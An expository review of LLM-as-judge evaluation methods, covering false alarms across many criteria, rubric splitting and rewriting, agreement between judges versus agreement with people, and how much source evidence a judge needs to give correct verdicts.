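Separate calls can be too strict overall even if each one is rarely wrong. If a judge wrongly flags a faultless response on each criterion with probability f, and these errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm among K criteria is

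1 − (1 − f)^K

| False-alarm rate per criterion | 5 criteria | 20 criteria | 57 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 44% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |

If a judge checks 57 rules with a 1% false-alarm rate on each, and its errors are independent, it would flag 44% of faultless responses at least once. Keeping that total to 5% would require a rate of about 0.09% per rule. Real errors are probably not independent, since a response that triggers one false alarm may trigger others. If so, the judge would wrongly flag fewer responses.

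Random false alarms would also make the combined verdict unstable. Suppose each of the 57 verdicts on a faultless scenario has a 1% chance of being a false alarm on any run. Each run would then have a 44% chance of flagging at least one violation, so two runs would agree on the combined verdict only 51% of the time, even though they would agree on any one rule 98% of the time. Splitting a question can therefore reduce agreement between runs if a single violation is enough to fail the answer.

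Liao and colleagues checked whether random variation of this kind explained their results by comparing majority verdicts over five runs for each rule and for the ruleset. The inconsistency rates hardly changed, so the separate and joint verdicts must differ systematically. Random false alarms therefore can't be the main cause, but repeated ones could be, such as a judge always failing plain factual answers for not being creative.

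### How accurate are verdicts on single criteria?

The 1% rate is only an illustration, and measuring the real rate requires human labels. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) collected such labels for 141 instructions, most of which set several requirements, such as writing exactly two sentences and avoiding the letter "e". A small open model responded to each instruction, and people labelled each of the 653 requirements "yes" (met), "partial" or "no". Three annotators labelled the same tenth of the instructions and agreed closely, with a chance-corrected score of 0.88.

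Lee and colleagues then tested seven models as judges, four of them both with and without reasoning. Each judge labelled all the requirements for a response in one call, so the benchmark measures how well judges handle a list of narrow questions, but not whether separate calls would have been more accurate.

Their accuracy ranged from 77.0% to 85.8%. People had labelled 555 of the requirements "yes", 65 "no" and 33 "partial", so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time. Only three of the 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting did better.

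Lee and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it uses the label with the share of the cases deserving that label that it finds. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, so the 33 "partial" cases together count as much as the 555 "yes" cases. The last column below gives the share of requirements that received more than one label over five runs at temperature 1.

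| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" (calculated) | 85.0% | 0.306 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8% | 0.598 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 85.3% | 0.529 | 24.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8% | 0.637 | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning | 82.2% | 0.585 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 77.5% | 0.592 | 9.5% |
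| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.441 | 35.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less accurate overall than always answering "yes", but it had the highest macro-F1 of any judge. Judges did best on "yes", worse on "no" and worst on "partial". Most judges labelled "partial" cases "yes" more often than "partial", so they still gave too much credit even when the question was narrow.

The totals also show that false alarms can be far more common than 1%. GPT-5.2 without reasoning mislabelled about 147 requirements. Only 98 requirements had a correct label other than "yes", so even if it got all of those wrong, it must also have mislabelled at least 49 of the 555 that were met, a false-alarm rate of at least 8.8%. At that rate, a response that met five independent requirements would have a 37% chance of being marked as failing at least one.

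These judges were no less stable with longer lists, and most of them changed their labels between runs most often when there were only two requirements. Lee and colleagues suggest that a longer list may break the task down more clearly. Their results are compatible with the rise that Liao and colleagues found, because Lee and colleagues counted changes to individual labels rather than mismatches in a combined verdict.

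Reordering the requirements or changing the prompt's layout changed between 2.9% and 10.5% of labels, excluding replies that a program couldn't read. These changes corrected mistakes about as often as they introduced them. Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models tested with and without it, but three of them changed their labels more often between runs when they used it.

### Why averaging steadies a score

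Averaging scores across criteria, unlike failing an answer on any violation, can let errors on different criteria partly cancel out. *Making LLM Graders Consistent*, a short forum post, proposes having a model devise a dozen or two criteria for judging a text, which then stay fixed. The judge scores each criterion from 1 to 10, ideally in separate calls, and the final grade is the average. The post offers no data, but a calculation shows when this should help.

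Suppose the error in each score has variance s², and the errors on any two criteria have correlation r. The variance of the average of k scores is

(1/k²) × [k·s² + k(k − 1)·r·s²] = s²(r + (1 − r)/k)

The first term in the square brackets comes from the individual scores, and the second comes from errors that the criteria share. With five criteria and a correlation of 0.5, the average has 60% of the variance of a single score. Using twenty criteria would reduce this only to 52.5%, and adding more could never bring it below 50%. If the errors were uncorrelated, the figure for five criteria would be 20%.

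Separate calls may be worth using because random variation in one call should be nearly independent of random variation in another, since the software samples each reply separately. In a single call, the earlier scores are part of the input for the later ones, so a generous first score may raise the rest. Separate calls don't remove every shared error, though, because a judge that favours long answers may still favour them on every criterion.

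However, the formula compares an average of several criteria with a score on one criterion, not with a single score for overall quality. An evaluator could ask the broad question five times and average the results, which would cut random variance to 20% of a single run's if the runs were independent. A fair test of splitting would therefore give both methods the same number of calls.

The post argues that the quality of the criteria affects accuracy but has little effect on consistency, so even somewhat arbitrary criteria, such as whether a poem has a strong first sentence, would give steady scores. This is as much a weakness as an advantage, because a score can be steady when the criteria are the wrong ones. The answer with the wrong hotel limit could score 0.75 on every run. If the evaluator added 16 more criteria about style and the answer met them all, the average would rise to 0.95.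 The added criteria would make the score steadier but hide the one mistake that matters to the employee.

### Split rubrics against expert grades

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested whether splitting a rubric brings a judge's scores closer to those of experts. The judges scored school essays, answers to specialist biology questions, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the mini versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all at temperature 0.

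The simplest method, giving the judge the whole rubric in one prompt and asking for one score, performed best overall. Another method used a separate call for each criterion and added up the yes-or-no verdicts. It suits tasks like the biology questions, for which experts had listed between 1 and 22 criteria. It had no consistent advantage, although Dev and colleagues think it may help small models or tasks with long rubrics.

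A more elaborate method did consistently worse than the simpler ones. It used a model to break the rubric into a hierarchy of criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm to set their weights from 85 synthetic examples. The poor results may therefore come from the generated criteria or the weights rather than from splitting the rubric. The item-by-item method is a cleaner test of splitting because it used the experts' own criteria.

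The single-rubric method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but Dev and colleagues compared it with baseline judges that also used a single rubric and ran on other models. The gain therefore comes mainly from the choice of model and doesn't measure the method's advantage over splitting the rubric. The researchers also used judges that are old by current standards, and left out reasoning models because of cost, speed and the difficulty of reproducing results. Newer judges might handle separate criteria better, or handle a whole rubric so well that splitting it helps even less.

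## Clearer wording of the criteria

Judges can disagree because a criterion allows two readings, as when one judge accepts a nearly correct hotel limit and another doesn't. Rewriting the criterion to allow only one reading should bring these judges into agreement. It will also make them more accurate if the remaining reading is the one the human labellers used, and less accurate if it isn't.

Suppose two judges check 100 answers, 20 of which give a slightly wrong limit. The labellers passed those 20. One judge also passes them and the other fails them, while both are right about the remaining 80.

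| Wording of the criterion | Judges agree | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with two readings | 80% | 90% |
| Rewritten to allow small differences | 100% | 100% |
| Rewritten to require the exact figure | 100% | 80% |

An editor who knows nothing about the labellers and picks a reading at random will raise agreement to 100%, but expected accuracy will stay at 90%. More generally, suppose a share q of judges already use the labellers' reading, and the editor picks that reading with probability p. Rewriting then changes expected accuracy on the disputed answers from q to p, so it improves accuracy only if the editor is better than the average judge at guessing what the labellers meant.

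An example of such a difference in reading comes from *GANDR* (2026), a system for answering legal questions. Two people and a model judge scored 120 answers from 1 to 5. The two people agreed almost perfectly (a weighted kappa of 0.979), but both gave a 5 to every answer that the judge gave a 4. The judge had a stricter threshold for a 5 than the one the two people shared. This did not change which answers passed, because 4 and 5 both counted as a pass.

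### Rewriting the criteria that judges dispute

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether an editor can use judges' disagreements to repair a rubric without human labels. The five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They scored news summaries from SummEval, responses to medical questions from HealthBench, and chatbot replies from USR Topical-Chat. All three datasets come with human ratings and the guidelines the raters followed, which served as the original rubrics.

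Claude Opus 5.5, as the editor, first split the SummEval and USR guidelines into short sub-criteria. HealthBench's 34 existing criteria brought the total to 75. The judges then applied each sub-criterion to a fifth of the data, and Han and Kim calculated how often pairs of judges gave different verdicts on it. For each quality being scored, such as fluency, the editor rewrote the most disputed sub-criteria, up to five but never more than half of that quality's list. It worked from the items on which the judges had disagreed and the reasons they gave. Where possible, it also attached examples that all five judges had passed or failed.

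The procedure also had a stage for moving sub-criteria from the judges to a program. The editor could choose from four automated checks: repeated phrases, cut-off endings, stray formatting, and word overlap with the source. The editor matched none of the 75 sub-criteria to a check, so the experiment did not test whether code would have done better.

Almost any edit might help, so Han and Kim included a control in which the editor rewrote the same number of sub-criteria, chosen at random from those the procedure had not selected. They also tested the original guideline, the unrewritten list of sub-criteria, a single rewrite of the whole guideline, and a published judging prompt for each dataset. The full evaluation took 129,770 requests. They fixed their hypotheses beforehand and decided to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

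The table shows the change after the editor rewrote the disputed sub-criteria, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Dataset | Alpha, compared with original | Alpha, compared with control | Agreement with people, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
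| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, the judges agreed with one another more, and the comparison with the control shows that it mattered which sub-criteria the editor rewrote. But the judges' average scores came no closer to the experts' scores. Han and Kim measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of summaries that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The original guideline gave a τ of 0.501, which without ties would mean that the judges' average scores and the experts' scores ordered about three pairs in four the same way. The interval for the change runs from a loss of almost 0.04 to a gain of about 0.02, so the result doesn't rule out an effect on accuracy.

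It also combines two changes: presenting the guideline as a list and rewriting its sub-criteria. The list format alone lowered alpha from 0.577 to 0.556 on SummEval and from 0.375 to 0.358 on HealthBench. On SummEval, τ also fell from 0.501 to 0.480, although that drop could be chance. Rewriting the disputed sub-criteria brought τ back up to 0.494, so the new wording may have helped a little after the list format made results worse. Rewriting the other sub-criteria as well raised τ to 0.516, but alpha reached only 0.572, still below its starting value.

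Agreement with people was lower after the disputed edits than after the control edits on all three datasets, though the intervals for the differences all included zero. Agreement was possibly lower because the editor found examples for only 12 of the 23 disputed sub-criteria, compared with 16 of the 23 control ones. Judges are probably right more often when unanimous, so the extra examples may have helped the control.

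HealthBench was a weak test of the procedure because the five rewritten criteria applied to only 120 of the 799 items, or 15%. Alpha would have had to rise by about 0.33 on those items to rise by 0.05 on the whole set. Agreement with physicians fell by 0.023, but the drop was not statistically significant after correction for the nine comparisons in the table. On USR, the gain in alpha was below the threshold, and the control edits produced most of it.

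When agreement between judges rose, agreement between runs did not always rise too. On SummEval, the share of repeated scores that differed fell from 10.2% to 5.1% for Gemini and from 24.6% to 21.4% for GPT-6 Luna, but it rose from 8.6% to 11.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 6.2% to 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Han and Kim warn that the editor and three of the judges are Claude models, so the edits may suit the way Claude reads a rubric. On SummEval, however, average kappa rose more among the three small non-Claude judges, which came from three companies (0.076), than among the three Claude judges (0.050). Other limitations are that the editor had only one attempt at each sub-criterion and that the judges may have seen SummEval in training. Han and Kim also changed several settings after committing to their protocol, but before the evaluation began.

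### A correct explanation with the wrong verdict

Before the main experiment, Han and Kim tested the judges on invented items, which exposed a problem with one HealthBench criterion. A response meets this criterion only if it does not ask the user for more information. In the test item, a user named the desk that a clinic directory listed for printed visit summaries, asked where to collect one, and said the directory gave all the information needed. The bad response asked which desk the directory named and what document the user was collecting.

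Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the response should fail because it contained follow-up questions. It then set "criteria_met" to true, which counts as a pass, but added that this value meant the response had failed. GPT-6 Luna also passed the response, but it returned only a score, so its reason is unknown.

The criterion states which value to output, so the mistake probably came from the negation rather than a gap in the instructions. An evaluator could ask the judge whether the response requests more information and have a program turn "yes" into a fail. The judge would then only have to report whether it found such a request, which Haiku did correctly.

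Han and Kim say their procedure is meant to find this kind of ambiguity, but it did not select this criterion for rewriting. A search for disagreement can miss a mistake that most judges make. Haiku and Luna gave the same wrong verdict, so a panel of just those two would have shown no disagreement on the item.

### When judges agree with one another but not with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement among model judges with agreement among people. Five models and three human raters scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Each figure below is an average correlation between two raters' scores.

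| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but a judge and a person agreed only 58% and 66% as much as two people did. The figure was 88% for task quality, which covers constraints that a rater can verify. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the judges share a notion of quality that differs from the human one. A rewrite of the criteria that makes judges agree more with each other could simply strengthen that notion.

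Averaging several judges helps only up to a point. Mukherjee and colleagues compared both the average score of all five judges and a single person's scores with the average of the other two people's scores. Converted from angles to correlations, the results on linguistic acceptability were about 0.38 for the judges and 0.43 for the person. On task quality, the judges did better than the person, at 0.63 against 0.55. The researchers estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would not match a person on the two subjective criteria, but for hallucinations the estimated gap is only about 0.01, too small to support a firm conclusion.

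If the same pattern holds for the travel assistant, agreement among judges is better evidence that the hotel limit is right than that the answer is polite. But task quality was the only verifiable criterion, so the contrast could partly reflect some other feature of task quality. The gap also varied greatly between languages and almost disappeared in Telugu.

*PReMISE* (2026), which compares methods of writing rubrics on four sets of preference data, found a similar split between agreement and accuracy. Judges agreed with each other most when they used rubrics from a method called AgentEval, with an alpha of 0.58. They chose the preferred answer most often, 68.7% of the time, when they used rubrics from another method, Auto-Rubric. Selecting rubrics by agreement alone would therefore have missed the most accurate ones.

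Wording can still have a large effect on consistency. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates the highest reliability that a single judge's ranking of models can reach, however many questions the benchmark contains. On MT-Bench, replacing a generic rubric with the benchmark's own judging protocol raised this ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. The ceiling depends on how much judges disagree about which models are better, and it doesn't measure whether people would agree with the judges.

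### Examples scored by people

Some rubric edits bring judges' scores closer to human scores. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored school essays on criteria such as ideas, organization and word choice. Human raters had already scored the essays with the original rubrics. The edited rubrics gave the judges additional context and three sample essays, one each with a high, medium and low human score.

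Both versions used a separate call for each criterion, so comparing them isolates the effect of the examples and context. With GPT-4o, the edits significantly raised agreement with people on all 13 combinations of essay topic and criterion. For word choice on one topic, τ rose from 0.452 to 0.554. With Llama, the edits significantly raised agreement on two combinations and lowered it on three. For word choice on the same topic, τ fell from 0.547 to 0.507.

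Before the edits, Llama was usually closer to the human raters than GPT-4o was, and the edits brought GPT-4o to roughly the same level. The examples may therefore have given GPT-4o information about the human scale that Llama already had. If so, adding examples to the prompt would do little to improve a judge that already follows that scale.

Huynh and colleagues also tested the judges on whether responses followed instructions, using yes-or-no questions written for each instruction. Examples made no significant difference on this task. They suggest this is because the examples used different questions from the ones the judge had to answer. A sample essay on the same topic shows where a human rater set the threshold, but an example about another instruction may not.

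Explaining the examples in a rubric may also matter. The original rubrics for an overall essay score contained 10 to 18 examples. When Huynh and colleagues cut these to three, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell on the two topics whose examples included explanations (from 0.437 to 0.387 on one) and rose on the topic whose examples did not. This comparison covers only three topics, and their rubrics differed in other ways.

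Judges also seem to rely on their own idea of quality whatever the rubric contains. GPT-4o scored essays overall and on the edited criteria, using two sets of rubrics that differ in part. For example, one includes spelling and punctuation, which the other excludes. Yet GPT-4o's two sets of scores agreed at a τ of 0.84 to 0.88, while the equivalent human scores agreed at only 0.59 to 0.68. Some of this gap arises because one model produced both sets of its scores, while different people produced the human ones.

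*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025), an older experiment, suggests that strong judges gain little from a detailed definition. Across eight datasets, GPT-4 Turbo's scores correlated with human scores at 0.414 on average when the prompt asked only about quality. Naming the criterion raised this to 0.468, and adding a definition and a description of each score raised it only to 0.469. The much smaller Llama 3 8B gained more from the full description, rising from 0.294 to 0.352. The extra detail also helped more on stories, where criteria such as surprise are less standard, than on chatbot replies.

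### Dropping disputed criteria

An evaluator can also remove a disputed criterion instead of rewriting it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, give each criterion a score of

(1 + a) / (2 + n)

where n is the number of answers judged and a is the number on which all the judges agreed. Their strictest setting keeps criteria that score at least 0.80. With ten answers, a criterion on which the judges agreed nine times scores 0.83 and stays, while one on which they agreed eight times scores 0.75 and goes.

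This is more forgiving than an earlier rule that required unanimity on every answer. Chen, Sun and colleagues point out that random error alone would eliminate most criteria under that rule, even if their wording were clear. If three judges each make an independent mistake on 4.5% of verdicts, they will all agree on any one answer about 87% of the time, but on all ten answers only about 25%.

On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, filtering criteria by agreement between judges raised the judges' agreement with the human labels (kappa) from 0.604 to 0.743. This seems at first to contradict Han and Kim, who also selected criteria by agreement between judges but did not find better agreement with people.

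But the two kappas cover different criteria. Suppose a judge gives the same number of verdicts on each of 100 criteria, and is right 95% of the time on the 60 clear ones and 60% of the time on the 40 disputed ones. Its overall accuracy is 81%. Dropping the disputed criteria raises that to 95% without changing any verdicts. If judges disagree about whether a nearly correct hotel limit should pass, dropping that criterion leaves them to assess clarity and politeness. They would agree more often but would no longer check the limit.

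How much the filter discarded therefore matters, but Chen, Sun and colleagues don't report this for JudgmentBench. On two sets of financial tasks, whose reference labels came from models, it discarded more than half of the criteria. The judges also remained more lenient than people after filtering. On JudgmentBench, between 55.6% and 62.9% of their verdicts were passes, compared with 47.1% of people's verdicts.

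On JudgmentBench, agreement among the judges on a criterion did little to predict whether they applied it as people did. The correlation between a criterion's score and the judges' agreement with people on it was only 0.127. On the financial tasks, where models made the labels, the correlation was almost 0.6. The paper describes the panel in another JudgmentBench experiment as a mixture of people and models. It says that filtering needed no human labels, but if the filter used that panel, it would have favoured criteria on which models and people already agreed.

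The three sets of results are compatible if clearer wording and knowledge of how the labellers read the criteria have different effects. Han and Kim's editor could remove an ambiguity but had no evidence about which reading the labellers used, because even its examples came from the judges. Huynh and colleagues used essay examples with human scores. Chen, Sun and colleagues changed which verdicts counted, not how judges interpreted a criterion. A direct test, which none of these papers includes, would involve rewriting the same disputed criteria twice, once with examples scored by judges and once with examples scored by people.

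Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous criteria, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. For the hotel limit, the evaluator could ask whoever wrote the policy whether a small difference is acceptable.

### Does the overall verdict follow from the criteria?

Clearer criteria can improve an overall verdict only if the judge bases its verdict on them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, propose a way to measure this, which they call schematic adherence. The judge scores each criterion and gives an overall score in the same reply. The evaluator then looks for the weighted sum of the criterion scores that best predicts the overall score:

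oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + … + βₖfᵢₖ + εᵢ

Here oᵢ is the overall score for item i, fᵢ₁ to fᵢₖ are its scores on the k criteria, the β values are weights estimated from the data, and εᵢ is the part that the criteria don't explain. The measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²

where ôᵢ is the predicted overall score and ō is the average. An R² of 1 means that the criterion scores determine the overall score exactly, and 0 means that they don't help to predict it. A second version adds squares and products of the criterion scores, in case the judge combines them in a less simple way, and Feuer and colleagues use the higher of the two results.

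A judge might give two travel answers identical scores for accuracy, coverage, clarity and politeness, but an overall score of 5 for one and 2 for the other. Any formula that uses only these four scores predicts the same overall score for both answers, so it can't explain the difference.

Feuer and colleagues applied the measure to Arena-Hard Auto, with correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style as the criteria.

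| Judge | Variation in overall scores that the criteria do not explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These models are old, and not all of the unexplained variance is error. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the kind of question, so a judge that gave correctness more weight in mathematics than in poetry would be following its instructions. Using a single set of weights for all questions would leave some of that difference unexplained. Random variation and unreadable replies, which Feuer and colleagues recorded as ties, also lower R².

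The judges that Liao and colleagues tested rarely contradicted themselves within a single reply. This may be because their prompt specified how to combine the verdicts, whereas the Arena-Hard prompt did not specify the weighting. Liao and colleagues' judges were also newer, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

A high R² is ambiguous because a judge might form an overall impression and then choose criterion scores to fit it. Feuer and colleagues found correlations above 0.93 between scores on most pairs of criteria, even though an answer can be correct without being concise. When scores are this closely correlated, the regression can't show which criteria influenced the verdict. An evaluator can test whether the judge scores each criterion separately by changing one quality at a time, for example by replacing only a correct hotel limit with a wrong one. The accuracy score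 should fall, but the politeness score should not change.

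## Choosing which evidence the judge sees

Even with a clear criterion, a judge needs the facts to apply it. If the travel policy allows 180 in capital cities, a judge checking that figure needs to see that exception and the employee's destination, but not the company's rules on rail tickets. An evaluator can safely narrow the input by cutting the rail rules, but cutting the exception could make the verdict wrong.

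### Items that look the same to the judge

Suppose the assistant answers 180 to two employees, only one of whom is going to a capital city. The first answer is right and the second is wrong. If the evaluator shows the judge the answer and the whole policy but leaves out the destination, the judge receives the same input both times. If it passes that input with probability p, it is right about the first answer with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. Its average accuracy is

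½ × [p + (1 − p)] = ½

This holds for every p, so a stronger model, a clearer criterion or more runs can't improve expected accuracy. More generally, if a share r of the items behind an identical input should pass, a judge's expected accuracy on them is at most the larger of r and 1 − r. If 30% of the employees who got this answer were going to capital cities, the judge would do best to fail every answer of 180, and it would be right 70% of the time. Two judges that did this would always agree with each other and give the same verdicts on repeated runs. General knowledge might help a judge estimate which case is more common, but it can't help the judge identify which one it is judging.

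Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, turn this argument into a condition for cutting material safely. Let w be the source material, h(w) what remains of it in the judge's input, and a(y, w) the correct verdict on an answer y. The cut is safe if

h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every y

Two sources may look the same after cutting only if every answer deserves the same verdict under both. This allows a lot of cutting. For example, if a judge only sees answers about hotels, two travel policies that differ only in their rail rules can look identical to it. If the policies differ in their rules for capital cities, the cut versions must keep that difference.

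Their example comes from RAGTruth, a collection of assistants' answers based on retrieved passages, in which people have marked the errors. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages did not allow it to say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in any of three runs. When it also saw the three passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot. The reply would have been correct if none of the passages had given a cost. A judge that sees only an agent's final reply has a similar problem when the reply doesn't show what the agent did.

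### The same judge with and without the source

The argument shows that a limit exists, but not how often it matters in practice. To find out, Kumar and colleagues ran the same judges with and without the source material on several public datasets, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed.

One of these, LLM-AggreFact, combines 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. The researchers took 100 claims from each dataset and scored the judges by balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it passes, so a judge that guesses at random or flags everything scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

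Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but using it did not make up for the missing document. With the document, Gemini's score rose from 0.575 to 0.795 and its false-alarm rate fell from 43% to 15%. These figures imply that the share of unsupported claims it flagged rose from about 58% to 74%.

These scores use the dataset's own labels. Many of the RAGTruth results are less certain because a small language model decided whether each problem the judge reported matched an error that people had marked. By this method, showing the judge the source raised recall, the share of marked errors it found, from 65% to 91%. A stricter method, based on overlap with the text the judge quoted, gave a recall of 95% without the source and 92% with it. Kumar and colleagues prefer the first method because the second credits a judge that quotes most of an answer without saying what is wrong. A second model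 mostly agreed with the first model's decisions on RAGTruth, but no person checked them.

All three authors work for a company, Hosho. They wrote down 83 predictions before testing them, and tested 81. Only 32 met the threshold set for them, although 50 went in the expected direction. Many of the failed predictions were exact quantities derived from a theory of control systems, whereas the main contrasts between judges with and without the source held up. The predictions were recorded in a private repository, so outsiders can't verify their dates.

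Showing the judge the source did not always help. It raised Gemini's balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. On translations from English into German and Russian, it reduced the share of errors that the judge found by 7 and 11 points, respectively. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the source drew the judge's attention to whether the meaning carried over, in languages that the judge reads less well than English.

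### How much of the source is enough

If a judge needs only the decisive material, extra documents should do little harm, and a short extract should work almost as well as the whole source. The tests on RAGTruth mostly fit these predictions. When the researchers mixed the right source with two, five or ten irrelevant documents, recall fell from 92.3% to 90.3%, 88.7% and 87.3% respectively. With ten, the judge still kept about 85% of the improvement from having the source.

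They then gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The table compares this extract with other ways of presenting the source, on 166 answers to questions. The false-alarm figure is the average number of mistaken complaints per faultless answer, counting any complaint the judge made in at least one of its three runs.

| What the judge received | Recall | False alarms per faultless answer |
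|---|---|---|
| Whole source | 0.927 | 3.36 |
| Closest sentences only (11%) | 0.908 | 3.73 |
| Source without those sentences | 0.870 | nearly three times as many |
| Whole source, numbered, with a citation required for each complaint | 0.922 | 2.88 |
| Evidence graph written out as text | 0.979 | 18.39 |

The extract kept 98% of the recall, which is less impressive than it sounds because the source without those sentences kept 94%, even though it lacked the passages most relevant to the answer. A judge tends to flag claims it can't find support for, and some of those claims will be wrong, so it can catch errors without seeing the relevant passages. The false alarms are much clearer evidence that the missing sentences mattered. Using the extract alone also produced slightly more false alarms, which is why that test missed its threshold. Only 33 of the 166 answers were faultless, so small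 differences in this column could be chance.

Keeping only the sentences most similar to a claim could also leave out an exception. In the travel policy, the sentence most similar to "the nightly hotel limit is 180" is probably the general rule, while the exception might be a footnote about capital cities that doesn't mention hotels. The result on RAGTruth is an average over answers, so it gives little indication of how often this happens.

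Selecting sentences did not solve the difficulty with long documents on HaluEval, a dataset that pairs correct answers with invented ones. Showing the judge the most relevant sentences changed its balanced accuracy on summaries from 0.692 to 0.680, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking the judge to restate the document first lowered its accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, although the restatements were mostly faithful.

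In a further experiment on the same 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues separated the effect of evidence from that of criteria by testing every combination of showing or withholding the question, the source and a list of requirements sorted by type. Showing the language-model judge the source accounted for the whole gain in recall, 32 points on average. The requirements removed the most false alarms, 3.59 per faultless answer, and the question improved neither measure. The researchers worked out this three-way split after their original prediction, which included a fourth factor, had failed. The results still suggest that an evaluator who wants fewer false alarms should start by making the requirements explicit rather than by cutting the source.

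### Material that misleads the judge

Irrelevant documents did little harm when the judge also had the right source, but a lot when it didn't. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the source with one of similar length from another item, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per faultless answer. Recall also rose, from 61% to 76%, apparently because the judge flagged more overall. With the right source, the judge found 92% of the errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per faultless answer.

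A reference answer seems a much safer substitute, since it is correct and usually shorter than the source. The researchers tested this on FRANK, a set of news summaries in which people had labelled each sentence, and on HaluEval questions that have one right answer. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| The judge also sees | News summaries | Questions with one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.565 | 0.645 |
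| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

On the summaries, the reference was useless on its own and made the judge less reliable when added to the article. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it saw only the article, 85% when it saw only the reference, and 70% when it saw both. Adding the reference removed 82% of the gain in precision (the share of flagged sentences that contain an error) that the article had brought. Two further runs gave almost the same results.

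A reference summary doesn't meet the condition for a safe cut. The same summary could fit two articles that differ in a detail it leaves out, and a sentence about that detail might be right for one and wrong for the other. The judge seems to have treated such sentences as errors because the reference did not mention those details. That explains why the reference fails on its own, but not why the judge favors it over the article when it has both. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, but they did not test this.

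A question with one right answer is different, because the reference determines the verdict. Part of the judge's high score still came from easy cases, since a correct answer repeats the reference almost word for word. The share of wrong answers it caught is a fairer comparison, at 88% with the reference and 85% with the source. Zheng and colleagues' mathematics test, in which a reference answer greatly reduced GPT-4's mistakes, also used questions with one right answer.

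Even the user's question can mislead a judge that has no evidence. On the HaluEval questions, a judge that saw the question and the answer wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers, while one that saw only the answer wrongly flagged 20%. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790 when the question was removed. Kumar and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They think the question led the judge to form its own answer and mark down any that differed. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not explain the whole change.

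### Replacing the judge with a graph of claims and evidence

Checking a claim may not require a large language model if the evaluator has already found the relevant evidence. Kumar and colleagues built an alternative from a much smaller entailment model, which estimates whether one piece of text follows from another.

Their program builds a graph whose nodes are the requirements, the claims in the answer and the sentences of the source. It links these nodes using the entailment model's scores, for example where a sentence supports a claim, conflicts with it, or covers a requirement. It then looks for patterns that indicate an error. For the hotel answer, a claim that the limit is 180 might have a conflict link to a sentence that gives 150 and no support links. The program reports the error with the nodes and probabilities behind it, so a person can see which sentence led to the report.

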